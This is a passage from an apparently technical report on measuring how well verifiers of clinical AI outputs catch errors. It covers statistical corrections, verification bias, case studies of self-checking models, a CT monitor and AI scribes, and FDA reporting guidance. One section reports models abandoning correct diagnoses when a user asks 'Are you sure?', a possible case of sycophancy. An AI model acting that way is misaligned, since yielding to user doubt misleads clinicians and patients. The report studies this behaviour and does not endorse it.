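The formula requires FAR and FRR, and estimating them takes a *calibration set*, a sample of candidates that have both a verdict and a human label of correct or wrong. The hospital can then run the verifier on a much larger *test set* without labels. Uncertainty comes from both sets. With n for the size of the test set, m₀ and m₁ for the wrong and correct candidates in the calibration set, and e for the generator error rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

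[S(1 − S) / n + e² × FAR(1 − FAR) / m₀ + (1 − e)² × FRR(1 − FRR) / m₁] / (1 − FRR − FAR)²

where S is the share accepted. Lee and colleagues build their interval from this, after adding imaginary cases to each count. Suppose the hospital uses the original 1,000 labelled readings to calibrate verifier A, then runs it on 10,000 new readings and finds that it accepts 88%. The interval for true accuracy runs from about 75% to 86%. Because the first term shrinks as n grows, running the verifier on more unlabelled readings would help a little, but most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

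Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treated the human votes as correct. Across six models, their 95% intervals contained the true share of wins in 95–99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

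Wrong and correct candidates contribute unequally to the variance, so the mix of labels matters. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample, such as ten candidates of each kind, and then aiming for this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ = (1 / S − 1) × √(FAR / FRR)

For verifier A, the ratio is 0.47, or about 320 wrong and 680 correct readings out of 1,000. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, but A's FAR is not small. Minimising the variance directly gives about 360 wrong and 640 correct. This narrows the interval for true accuracy only from ±5.5 points to ±5.2, but the interval for FAR from ±6.7 to ±5.0. Nobody knows which readings are wrong before labelling them, but a hospital could get the desired mix from past cases with known outcomes, if those cases resemble its current ones.

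In this example, the hospital is better off estimating the generator's accuracy from the labels alone, without the verifier. Of the 1,000 labelled readings, 800 were correct, which gives 80% with a margin of ±2.5 points. When the generator is right 80% of the time and FAR and FRR are equal, the correction beats the labels alone only if both rates are below about 11%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

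### When conditions change

The correction is more useful when the labels come from a different period or place. Suppose a hospital calibrated verifier A last year, when 20% of readings were wrong, but it now receives harder cases, and 40% of readings are wrong. The old labels would still give an accuracy of 80%. A now accepts 81% of readings, and the formula gives the true accuracy, (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 60%.

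This works only if FAR and FRR haven't changed. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic when the judge and its prompt stay the same, but they acknowledge that an answer's length or style could affect the judge differently in the two sets. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and then averaging.

Evidence from earlier sections suggests that the assumption often fails when the generator changes, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Suppose the upgraded generator errs on 2% of readings and verifier A accepts 80% of its subtler errors instead of 60%. A then accepts 94.7% of all readings. With the old FAR, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.1%, so the hospital would estimate an error rate of 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

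Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can badly distort the comparison between them. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but by the judge's uncorrected verdicts it was 12.7 points behind. After correction with one set of error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, with a Youden's J (1 − FAR − FRR) of 0.09 compared with 0.38. When each model was given its own error rates, the interval included the true difference but was very wide, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

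Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator before sharing labels between them. A clear difference in J suggests that labels should not be shared, but sharing can cause errors even when no clear difference is found. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the models were almost equal.

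### Why the correction breaks down for weak verifiers

The formula divides by J, which is zero when FAR and FRR add up to one. The verifier then accepts wrong candidates at the same rate as correct ones, so the share it accepts doesn't depend on how many are correct, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Close to that point, small errors in the estimated rates have large effects. A verifier with the average rates from the medical image audit (a FAR of 71% and an FRR of 19%) accepts 79% of readings from a generator that is right 80% of the time, and the formula gives 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%. If the hospital had estimated the FRR at 22%, the formula would give 0.08 / 0.07 = 114%. With the same 1,000 labels and 10,000 unlabelled readings as before, this verifier's margin would be about ±26 points, compared with ±5.5 for verifier A.

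Impossible values also occur in practice. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a related correction raised 30 of 35 scores above 100%, and for 28 of them the whole confidence interval was above 100%. That correction used each judge's accuracy for each position of the answers in a pair, so a low J may not be the cause. A hospital that gets such a result should question the error rates it used, not just round the score down to 100%.

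### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same two sets of data but subtracts the verifier's bias from its acceptance rate in the test set. The bias is the verifier's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy, both measured in the calibration set. Andrade and colleagues reported this difference as the Bias statistic. For verifier A it is +8 points, so PPI gives 88% − 8% = 80%.

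Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the verifier is perfect. They also examine a refinement, PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in the calibration set and adjusts it:

True accuracy = accuracy in calibration set + λ × (share accepted in test set − share accepted in calibration set)

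The number λ determines how much weight the verdicts get. The best value falls towards zero as J does, so with a useless verifier PPI++ uses only the human labels. The table shows approximate 95% margins for the hospital's 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled readings, assuming both sets come from the same population.

| Method | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
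| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 points | ±2.0 points |

Chen and colleagues found larger differences when labels were scarce. They used votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as the calibration set. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, for the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++.

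The Rogan–Gladen correction does not use the share of correct answers in the calibration set. This is part of why it is less precise, but also why it can stay accurate when that share changes. In the earlier example, where the share of wrong readings rose from 20% to 40%, the true figure is 60%. PPI would subtract last year's 8 points from the new acceptance rate of 81% and get 73%, while PPI++ would get about 77%. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases and leave such shifts to future work.

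A hospital that can label a random sample of its current readings should therefore use PPI++. If it has only old labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice, provided it has reason to believe FAR and FRR are unchanged and J is not small. PPI estimates only the generator's accuracy, so a hospital that uses it still has to calculate FAR and FRR from labelled cases.

### Reviewing only the rejected outputs

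In everyday use, a hospital will mostly collect labels on the outputs its verifier rejects, because staff review those. Of 1,000 readings, verifier A rejects 120. Staff find that 80 of these were wrong and 40 were correct, but they don't review the 880 readings that A accepted, 120 of which were also wrong. Their labels would be the same if A had accepted no wrong readings.

Calculating FAR from the reviewed readings gives an even worse estimate, 0%, because all 80 errors that the hospital knows about were rejected. The same readings give an FRR of 100%, because all 40 known to be correct were also rejected.

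Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive test, often because that test is invasive or expensive. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out patients who didn't get the definitive test makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. For a verifier, a positive test corresponds to a rejected output, so FAR looks too low and FRR too high.

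The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted outputs as well. Suppose the hospital audits 88 of the 880 accepted readings, one in ten, and finds 12 wrong and 76 correct. It must not simply pool these with the rejected readings, which would give a FAR of 12 / 92, or 13%. Each audited reading stands for ten, so the estimates are:

- Wrong readings accepted = 12 × 10 = 120
- FAR = 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%
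- Correct readings accepted = 76 × 10 = 760
- FRR = 40 / (40 + 760) = 5%

An audit of this size leaves a wide margin of error. The interval for the share of accepted readings that are wrong is 8–23%, which corresponds to a FAR between 46% and 71%. Auditing 300 accepted readings would narrow the FAR range to about 53–67%.

With a better generator, a small audit may find no errors. When only 20 of 1,000 readings are wrong, verifier A accepts 943 readings, of which 12 are wrong. An audit of 88 accepted readings would miss all 12 about a third of the time, giving an estimated FAR of zero. By the rule of three, up to 3.4% of the accepted readings could still be wrong. That would mean A accepted 32 wrong readings and caught 8, so the true FAR could be as high as 80%. A simulation study of diagnostic tests, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*,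 likewise found that the standard corrections perform poorly when a study finds few missed cases.

The hospital also has to check accepted and rejected readings in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The reference standard was an angiogram, but only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had one. The researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it sent rejected readings to a panel of radiologists but treated accepted ones as correct unless someone complained. Unnoticed errors would then count as correct acceptances, and FAR would again look too low.

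## What is known about checkers in clinical AI

Few clinical studies of AI checkers report a false acceptance rate or a false rejection rate, but some publish enough counts to calculate them. Others report only the whole system's accuracy after the check. That figure combines cases where the generator never proposed the correct diagnosis with cases where the checker accepted a wrong diagnosis or rejected a correct one.

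### Self-verification of psychiatric diagnoses

In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave four models 106 case descriptions from a psychiatry casebook. Each model listed its diagnoses for each case, and the casebook authors' diagnoses were the reference standard. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly, while o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out reasoning first.

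The check then compared the diagnoses on each list in pairs. For each pair, the same model, in a fresh context, determined whether the patient needed both diagnoses or whether one explained the other better. If it chose only one, the system deleted the other. The check could not add diagnoses.

The study reports *positive predictive value*, the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, and *sensitivity*, the share of the authors' diagnoses that appeared on the list. The check raised positive predictive value by 7 to 10 percentage points for the two models without reasoning and by 2 to 4 points for the two reasoning models. The overall effect was statistically significant. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

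Neither measure is an error rate of the check, but the published counts are enough to calculate FAR and FRR if each listed diagnosis is treated as a candidate. FAR is then the share of wrong diagnoses that stayed on the list after the check, and FRR is the share of correct diagnoses that disappeared from it.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses, before and after | Correct diagnoses, before and after | FAR | FRR |
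|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133, then 79 | 124, then 121 | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 108, then 72 | 125, then 120 | 67% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86, then 67 | 127, then 121 | 78% | 5% |
| o3-pro | 48, then 40 | 135, then 126 | 83% | 7% |

The check performed best on the weakest list of diagnoses. It deleted 54 wrong diagnoses and only 3 correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's list, but 8 wrong and 9 correct ones from o3-pro's. Sarma and colleagues describe o3-pro with the check as the best performer overall, and it has the highest positive predictive value. But nearly all of that predictive value came from the generator, and a clinician who worries more about losing a correct diagnosis than about seeing a wrong one would do better to use o3-pro without the check.

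The false-negative count for o3-pro also combines the model's errors with the check's. The study records 37 false negatives after the check. The model never proposed 28 of those diagnoses, and the check deleted the other 9, so a better verifier could have prevented only those 9.

A filter that only deletes diagnoses can't raise sensitivity, and sensitivity fell in all four models. Across the four, the check deleted 23 of 511 correct diagnoses. The study was too small to distinguish this small loss from chance, but that doesn't show there was no loss.

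Part of the high FAR comes from the design. A list with a single diagnosis skipped the check, so a lone wrong diagnosis always passed. o3-pro wrote the shortest lists, averaging 1.7 diagnoses per case, so its answers probably skipped the check most often. The main results don't include the number of lists that skipped it. If the rates covered only the diagnoses that the model compared, FAR would be lower and FRR higher.

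The system also stopped once one diagnosis remained, so it could never reject every diagnosis for a patient who had no disorder. One of the 106 cases had no applicable diagnosis, and every model gave it at least one. The question in the prompt was whether two diagnoses overlapped, not whether either was right, so two unrelated wrong diagnoses could both remain.

The cases were written for teaching, and between a quarter and a half of the diagnoses the models listed were wrong. A better generator would list fewer wrong diagnoses for the same check to remove, and a larger number of correct ones that it could remove by mistake.

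### Asking a model whether it is sure

A simpler check is to ask the model "Are you sure?" and count its answer as accepted if it keeps it and rejected if it changes it.

The largest medical test of this seems to be by Samsel, Dharma and colleagues (2026), in *Too Agreeable to Be Accurate?*, who put the question to ten models after they had diagnosed written cases. According to Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, the question came with no new clinical information, and overall accuracy fell because the models changed more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong ones to correct ones.

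The models may have been able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, despite the net loss in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right. When asked if it is sure, it abandons 10% of its correct answers and fixes 35% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 correct answers and gains 7, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the model was at least 3.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

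In *ChatGPT’s Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*, two older models answered 74 exam questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 40 right and then changed 24 of those correct answers, an FRR of 60%. GPT-4o mini got 48 right and changed 18, an FRR of 38%.

The published counts give only an upper bound on FAR. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 12 of its 34 wrong answers and GPT-4o mini corrected 12 of its 26, so FAR was at most 65% and 54%, respectively. The true rates may be lower because a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which is a correct rejection followed by a second mistake, and the counts don't separate this from keeping the original answer. Neither model's overall change in accuracy was statistically significant.

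*Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* asked several models 40 questions on subjects such as ethics, communication and patient safety, and gave every model the same follow-up question. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 answers, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The other models, including its successor o1, never changed an answer. The paper describes this consistency as an advance.

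The o1 model may well be a better generator for it, but when used as a verifier it accepted every answer, right or wrong, so its verdicts gave no information about which answers were correct.

o1-preview did much better than that. It began with 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, and ended with 31 correct. If each question counts once, only one combination of 12 changes fits those totals. The model abandoned 8 correct answers, corrected 3 wrong ones and swapped the last wrong answer for another wrong one. Its FRR was 22% and its FAR was 0%, though with only four wrong answers the true FAR could be as high as 53%.

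The model with the best verdicts was also the one whose score dropped, because its second answer was adopted automatically. If a clinician had reviewed the 12 changed answers instead, they would have found all four errors, and the other eight reviews would have been unnecessary.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" also hints that the user has doubts, so a change of answer may be sycophancy. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this pressure in ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using medical conversations in which a simulated user pushed back harder at each turn. Their measure, *Resistance*, records how far the model departs from the user's position. Resistance is desirable only when the model is right, so using it to measure checking would require separate values for when the model is right and when it is wrong.

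### Checking generated text against the patient's record

Hospitals also use language models to write longer documents, such as the summary of a patient's stay. A verifier can check these against the patient's record, which is closer to looking something up than to diagnosing the patient again.

The best-known system of this kind is VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). It breaks a generated summary into simple statements, retrieves related passages from the patient's electronic record for each one, and has a language model judge whether the record supports the statement. The reference standard was clinicians' labels, with disagreements resolved. VeriFact agreed with these labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

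Agreement is a form of accuracy, so it also doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Suppose that 10% of the statements in a set of summaries have no support in the record, and that each verdict is either accept or reject. A verifier that agrees with clinicians 92.7% of the time makes 73 mistakes per 1,000 statements. If all 73 are false acceptances, it passes 73 of the 100 unsupported statements, a FAR of 73%. If all are false rejections, it rejects 73 of the 900 supported statements, so its FAR is zero and its FRR is about 8%.

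The comparison also overstates VeriFact's performance relative to clinicians. The clinicians' 88.5% measures agreement between individual clinicians, whereas VeriFact's figure measures agreement with labels from which the researchers had removed much of the individual disagreement. An individual clinician would probably score higher against those labels.

This method can't detect two kinds of error, however well it works. If the record itself is wrong, it can fully support a false statement. And a verifier that checks each statement in a summary won't detect an omission, such as an allergy the summary doesn't mention.

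### A monitor for brain-bleed detection

Radiology departments use commercial software to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals usually can't inspect how this software works, and radiologists have no indication of which outputs to doubt. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor at Stanford that needs only the scan and the software's output.

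The *Ensembled Monitoring Model* consists of five neural networks trained for the same task as the software it monitors. Each network classifies the scan as showing a bleed or no bleed. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the software, and low agreement suggests that the radiologist should not rely on the software's result.

The researchers tested the monitor with a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, using 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The product was right on 2,327 scans and wrong on 592. The next table divides the scans by the product's result and by whether all five networks agreed.

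| Product's output | Product right, all agree | Product right, some disagree | Product wrong, some disagree | Product wrong, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No bleed | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |
| Total | 1,479 | 848 | 454 | 138 |

(The paper labels the rows positive and negative. Its totals work only if those words refer to the product's output and not to the patient's condition.)

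The product missed 415 + 117 = 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. These misses are the product's diagnostic errors. The monitor's errors are in the two columns where it agreed with a wrong output or disagreed with a right one. If any disagreement counts as an alarm, the monitor's FAR is 23% (138 of 592 wrong outputs) and its FRR is 36% (848 of 2,327 right outputs).

All six systems failed on the same 138 scans, which account for 23% of the product's mistakes. Fang and colleagues describe these failures as about 4% of cases, but most cases contained no error to catch. The 138 scans mainly showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding, such as calcium deposits or tumours. The researchers warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give a clinician false confidence.

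An alarm on 45% of scans would be unworkable, so stricter thresholds were proposed. Under these, the monitor signals decreased confidence if two or fewer of the five networks agree with the product's report of a bleed, or if none agree with its report of no bleed.

The paper doesn't give the monitor's FAR at these thresholds, but its other figures imply one. In a setting where 15% of patients have a bleed, the product is right on 93% of the scans it calls clear, so the other 7% are missed bleeds. Having a radiologist correct the flagged scans raises this accuracy by a relative 1.4%, or about 1.3 percentage points. The monitor must therefore have flagged about 1.3 of every 7 missed bleeds, or 19%. The figures for settings where 5% and 30% of patients have a bleed give nearly the same result.

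The same reasoning gives the other rates. The paper doesn't make clear which denominator its false-alarm percentages use, but the percentages across the three settings fit best if it is all scans.

| Product's output | FAR, any disagreement | FRR, any disagreement | FAR, proposed thresholds | FRR, proposed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 35% | 19% | about 68% | about 5% |
| No bleed | 22% | 45% | about 81% | about 2% |
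| All scans | 23% | 36% | about 80% | about 3% |

At its intended thresholds, the monitor would raise no low-confidence alarm for roughly four in five of the product's mistakes. Scans with partial agreement would be labelled "similar confidence", which might prompt some extra care, but the proposed extra review applies only to low-confidence scans.

Fang and colleagues also compared the relative gain in accuracy with the false-alarm rate. When the product reported a bleed, they judged the balance favourable in every setting. When it reported no bleed, they judged it favourable only where 30% of patients had a bleed; where 5% did, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% and the gain in accuracy was 0.41%.

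That comparison gives a needless review the same weight as a missed bleed. Per 1,000 scans in the 5% setting, the product misses about 20 bleeds. The monitor flags about 4 of them, along with about 14 scans that really are clear. A radiologist would take a second look at three or four clear scans for each missed bleed found, and most hospitals would presumably accept that. The more serious problem is the 16 missed bleeds that the monitor doesn't flag.

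All of these gains depend on the assumption that the radiologist always reads a flagged scan correctly. No radiologist worked with the monitor, so the study couldn't measure whether alarms changed anyone's reading or whether the absence of an alarm made them less careful. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on the same system, says the monitor can reduce radiologists' cognitive burden, which is plausible but has not yet been measured.

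The monitor might also do worse with other products. The researchers trained its networks on a public set of scans, and they don't know whether the product's maker used the same set. If it did, the six systems would be more likely to share mistakes. The researchers also tested a second, open-source detector, which they trained on one half of the public set while training the monitor on the other half to avoid this overlap. They report that the alarms were similarly useful.

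### Safety alerts during a visit

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work, whereas in the systems described so far software checks software. The tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters during a visit and raises an alert when it detects a possible mistake in the notes, diagnosis or treatment. The clinician is the generator in this system and can ignore the alert.

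*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits by clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the study.

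This is the only work here that measured what happened in real care, which matters more to a patient than the alerts' error rates. But the 16% can't be converted into a FAR because it combines how often the tool spotted an error, how often clinicians acted on the alert, and how often a false alert led them to change a correct decision. If clinicians acted on every correct alert and false alerts did no harm, the tool could have caught as few as 16% of diagnostic errors. If they acted on only half of the correct alerts, it would have had to catch 32%.

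To improve the tool, a clinic would need to know whether the model misses most errors or catches them but physicians ignore its alerts. A better model or prompt could address missed errors. If physicians are ignoring correct alerts, the tool needs fewer false alarms, to limit alarm fatigue, or a better way of presenting the true ones. To find out which problem the tool has, physicians would have to rate the alerts as well as the visits, including a sample of visits that raised no alert.

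### The clinician who signs an AI-written note

The most common verifier in clinical AI may be a person. AI scribes draft a note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician has to read, correct and sign it. The scribe is the generator, the draft note is the candidate, and the clinician's signature is an acceptance.

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) examines what official bodies expect of this check. Atiku analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. The strongest agreement among those 13 is that the clinician must check the note, which they treat as the central safeguard. They contain much less about how to do the check or how long it should take. Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction" because the text counts as a harmless draft on the assumption that somebody will review it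 properly.

The documents list different errors for the clinician to catch. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of invented diagnoses, omitted treatment steps and confusion between words such as "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board warns that "does" can turn into "does not". NHS England adds the risk that clinicians will come to rely too much on the tool.

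Clinicians probably miss invented diagnoses, reversed negations and omissions at different rates. An invented diagnosis should stand out to someone who has just seen the patient. Noticing a reversed negation takes close reading, and the clinician has to remember what was said to notice an omission. A single FAR for clinician review would not show these differences.

Guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by requiring scribe software to flag unreviewed content and prevent its disclosure until somebody has reviewed it. This ensures that a verdict exists, but it can't show whether the clinician read the note before signing it.

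The guidance also reports that an NHS centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every scribe it tested. The centre also found that a supplier's accuracy changed over time, because suppliers regularly update their algorithms. Di Palma and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians in which one scribe reduced the time spent on notes and another did not reduce it significantly. The trial also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies.

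All of these are errors in the draft. They show that clinicians have errors to catch, but not how often they catch them. Atiku's analysis can't supply that figure either, because it examined documents and not clinicians at work. Atiku coded the documents alone and left out advice from professional associations such as the British Medical Association, which may include more on how to review a note but wouldn't measure how well reviewing works.

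The time savings make that measurement more important. If a clinician saves five minutes on a note, some of the saving may come from not typing and some from not reading. Only the time saved on typing is a real gain, and a trial that measures only time can't separate the two.

A hospital could measure how well clinicians check the scribe's drafts if it kept the recording, the draft and the signed note for a sample of visits. A reviewer would use the recording to mark each statement in the draft as right or wrong, and to list anything important that the draft left out. Errors left uncorrected in the signed note are false acceptances. Correct statements that the clinician made wrong, or deleted although they belonged in the note, are false rejections.

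The hospital would have to say whether it was counting errors or notes. Suppose a draft contains three errors and the clinician has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. FAR per error is 20%, but the chance that the clinician signs the note with at least one error left in it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A vendor would prefer to report the per-error figure because it is lower, even though the per-note figure might matter more to a patient whose record contains an error.

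### What the clinical studies report

The table below collects the evidence. Rates labeled "from counts" are calculated from published counts, and rates labeled "estimated" also depend on rounded percentages.

| Component | Evidence | Reported FAR | Reported FRR | Missing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification of psychiatric diagnoses | Sarma and colleagues: 106 teaching cases, four models | None; 59–83% from counts | None; 2–7% from counts | Number of lists that skipped the check; real patients |
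| "Are you sure?", diagnosis | Samsel and colleagues: written cases, ten models | Net loss of accuracy doesn't determine it | Net loss of accuracy doesn't determine it | Separation of the verdict from the new answer |
| "Are you sure?", Portuguese exam | *ChatGPT’s Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*: 74 questions, two older models | None; at most 54–65% from counts | None; 38–60% from counts | Wrong answers changed to other wrong answers |
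| "Are you sure?", social skills | *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*: 40 questions | None; 0% for o1-preview and 100% for the others, from counts | None; 22% for o1-preview and 0% for the others, from counts | Enough wrong answers to estimate FAR |
| Checking text against the record | Chung and colleagues: statements from hospital summaries | Agreement of 92.7% doesn't determine it | Agreement of 92.7% doesn't determine it | Omissions; errors in the record itself |
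| Brain-bleed monitor, any disagreement | Fang and colleagues: 2,919 scans | None; 23% from counts | None; 36% from counts | Radiologists' response to the alarms |
| Brain-bleed monitor, proposed thresholds | Fang and colleagues: same scans | None; about 80%, estimated | False alarms as a share of scans; FRR about 3%, estimated | Counts at each threshold; radiologists' response |
| Safety alerts during visits | Korom and colleagues: 39,849 visits, 15 clinics | Fall in clinicians' errors doesn't determine it | Fall in clinicians' errors doesn't determine it | Separate effects of detection, response and false alerts |
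| Clinician review of AI-written notes | Atiku: 74 guidance documents | Not measured | Not measured | Miss rates by type of error; time spent on review |

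## What reporting guidelines and medical device rules already require

Medical regulators and standards bodies began asking for separate false-positive and false-negative rates long before hospitals used language models. They mostly ask for the error rates of a device's final output, or of an algorithm that examines the patient, so a manufacturer can usually comply without measuring how well a verifier inside the device catches its mistakes.

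### Diagnostic tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests that give a positive or negative result. It calls sensitivity and specificity distinct and equally important, and says that "FDA recommends they be presented together".

The agency also recommends reporting the full two-by-two table, a 95% confidence interval for each rate, and each rate as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%. The fraction makes a small sample obvious. For example, the FAR of 0% for o1-preview in the previous section would appear as 0/4.

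None of this is binding. "Should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

Some of the more detailed advice covers problems that verifiers share, such as missing verdicts. FDA warns that discarding results that are neither positive nor negative will probably bias the estimates. One option it suggests is to calculate the rates twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. If a verifier accepts 100 of 200 wrong readings, rejects 70 and gives no verdict on 30, discarding the 30 gives a FAR of 59%. Counting them as acceptances gives 65% and counting them as rejections gives 50%, which shows how much the missing verdicts could change the rate.

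The guidance also covers cases where no reference standard exists and a manufacturer can only compare the new test with another imperfect one. FDA asks manufacturers to call the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* in these cases, instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculation is the same, but the names differ because two tests can agree and both be wrong. FDA discourages reporting overall agreement or Cohen's kappa alone, since overall agreement can be good when one of the two separate figures is very low. A developer who scores a verifier against another language model's verdicts has likewise measured agreement, not FAR and FRR.

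A related mistake is *discrepant resolution*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where the new test and the comparison disagree. Suppose a hospital scores verifier A against one radiologist's labels, and the two disagree on 160 of 1,000 readings. A panel rereads those 160 and sides with the verifier on 40, so the verifier's measured accuracy rises from 84% to 88%. The panel never saw the other 840 readings, so any errors the verifier and the radiologist both missed still count as successes. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the verifier's score but never lower it. FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from such rechecks alone, even when the panel is a true reference standard.

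The FDA recommends including difficult cases too, because a study of only very healthy and very sick patients makes a diagnostic test look better than it is. The long failed attempts in the agent experiments likewise made verifiers look better than they were, because those attempts were easy to reject.

All of this advice would suit a verifier, but the guidance probably doesn't apply to one. A diagnostic test detects a *target condition*, which the guidance defines as a disease or another identifiable condition within a patient, whereas a verifier detects faults in another component's output. If an X-ray system wrongly reports a collapsed lung, the patient may be healthy, and the only thing for the verifier to detect is the system's error.

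### Heart-rhythm alarms

The alarm on a bedside heart monitor is a closer precedent because it is one component of a larger device and has its own error rates. FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003) covers algorithms that watch an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and raise an alarm when the rhythm is abnormal. It includes this instruction: "You should report accuracy as specificity and sensitivity."

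This document has more force than the 2007 guidance because it is a *special control*, a condition that FDA attaches to a particular type of moderate-risk device. A manufacturer must show that its device addresses the issues in the document, either by following the recommendations or by providing equivalent assurance another way.

The document also applies to arrhythmia detectors in patient monitors that measure blood pressure, temperature and oxygen. FDA has therefore treated a component's error rates separately for more than 20 years. However, an arrhythmia detector monitors the patient's heart rather than the output of another algorithm.

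FDA recommends testing the algorithm on at least two sets of recordings that the developers did not use to build it, with at least three cardiologists labelling the rhythms. It accepts simulated recordings only where real examples of an arrhythmia are too scarce, and the manufacturer should then submit evidence that the arrhythmia is rare. A developer who plants errors in correct readings to test a verifier could reasonably meet the same condition by showing that real errors are too scarce. FDA also believes that a device tested only on particular arrhythmias should be labelled only for those.

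For the test method, FDA refers manufacturers to EC57, a document from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The edition FDA cited, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (1998), is for "testing algorithms, not entire systems". It is also "not a performance standard", meaning it sets out how to test and report but not how good the results have to be. The most recent edition, published in 2012 and reaffirmed in 2020, keeps the same scope.

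EC57 requires results for each patient recording as well as totals. Suppose an algorithm detects 890 of 900 abnormal beats in one recording and 2 of 10 in another. The pooled sensitivity is 98%, but the algorithm misses 80% of the second patient's abnormal beats. Similarly, a verifier's pooled FAR could be low even if its FAR for some patients is high, if most of the wrong readings came from a few easily checked patients.

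Some algorithms stop analysing when the signal is too noisy. AAMI also requires testers to report the total time an algorithm was shut down and the share of beats it missed during that time. Under a similar rule, testers of a verifier that gave no verdict on blurred X-rays would have to include those X-rays in their results.

EC57 mostly pairs sensitivity with *positive predictivity*, the share of detections that were real, because specificity requires a count of true negatives and a continuous recording has no natural way to count the moments without a heartbeat. For abnormal beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, normal beats can serve as negatives, so the tester must also report a false positive rate. A monitor that checks a scribe's running transcript has the same problem until the hospital decides whether to count words, sentences or notes.

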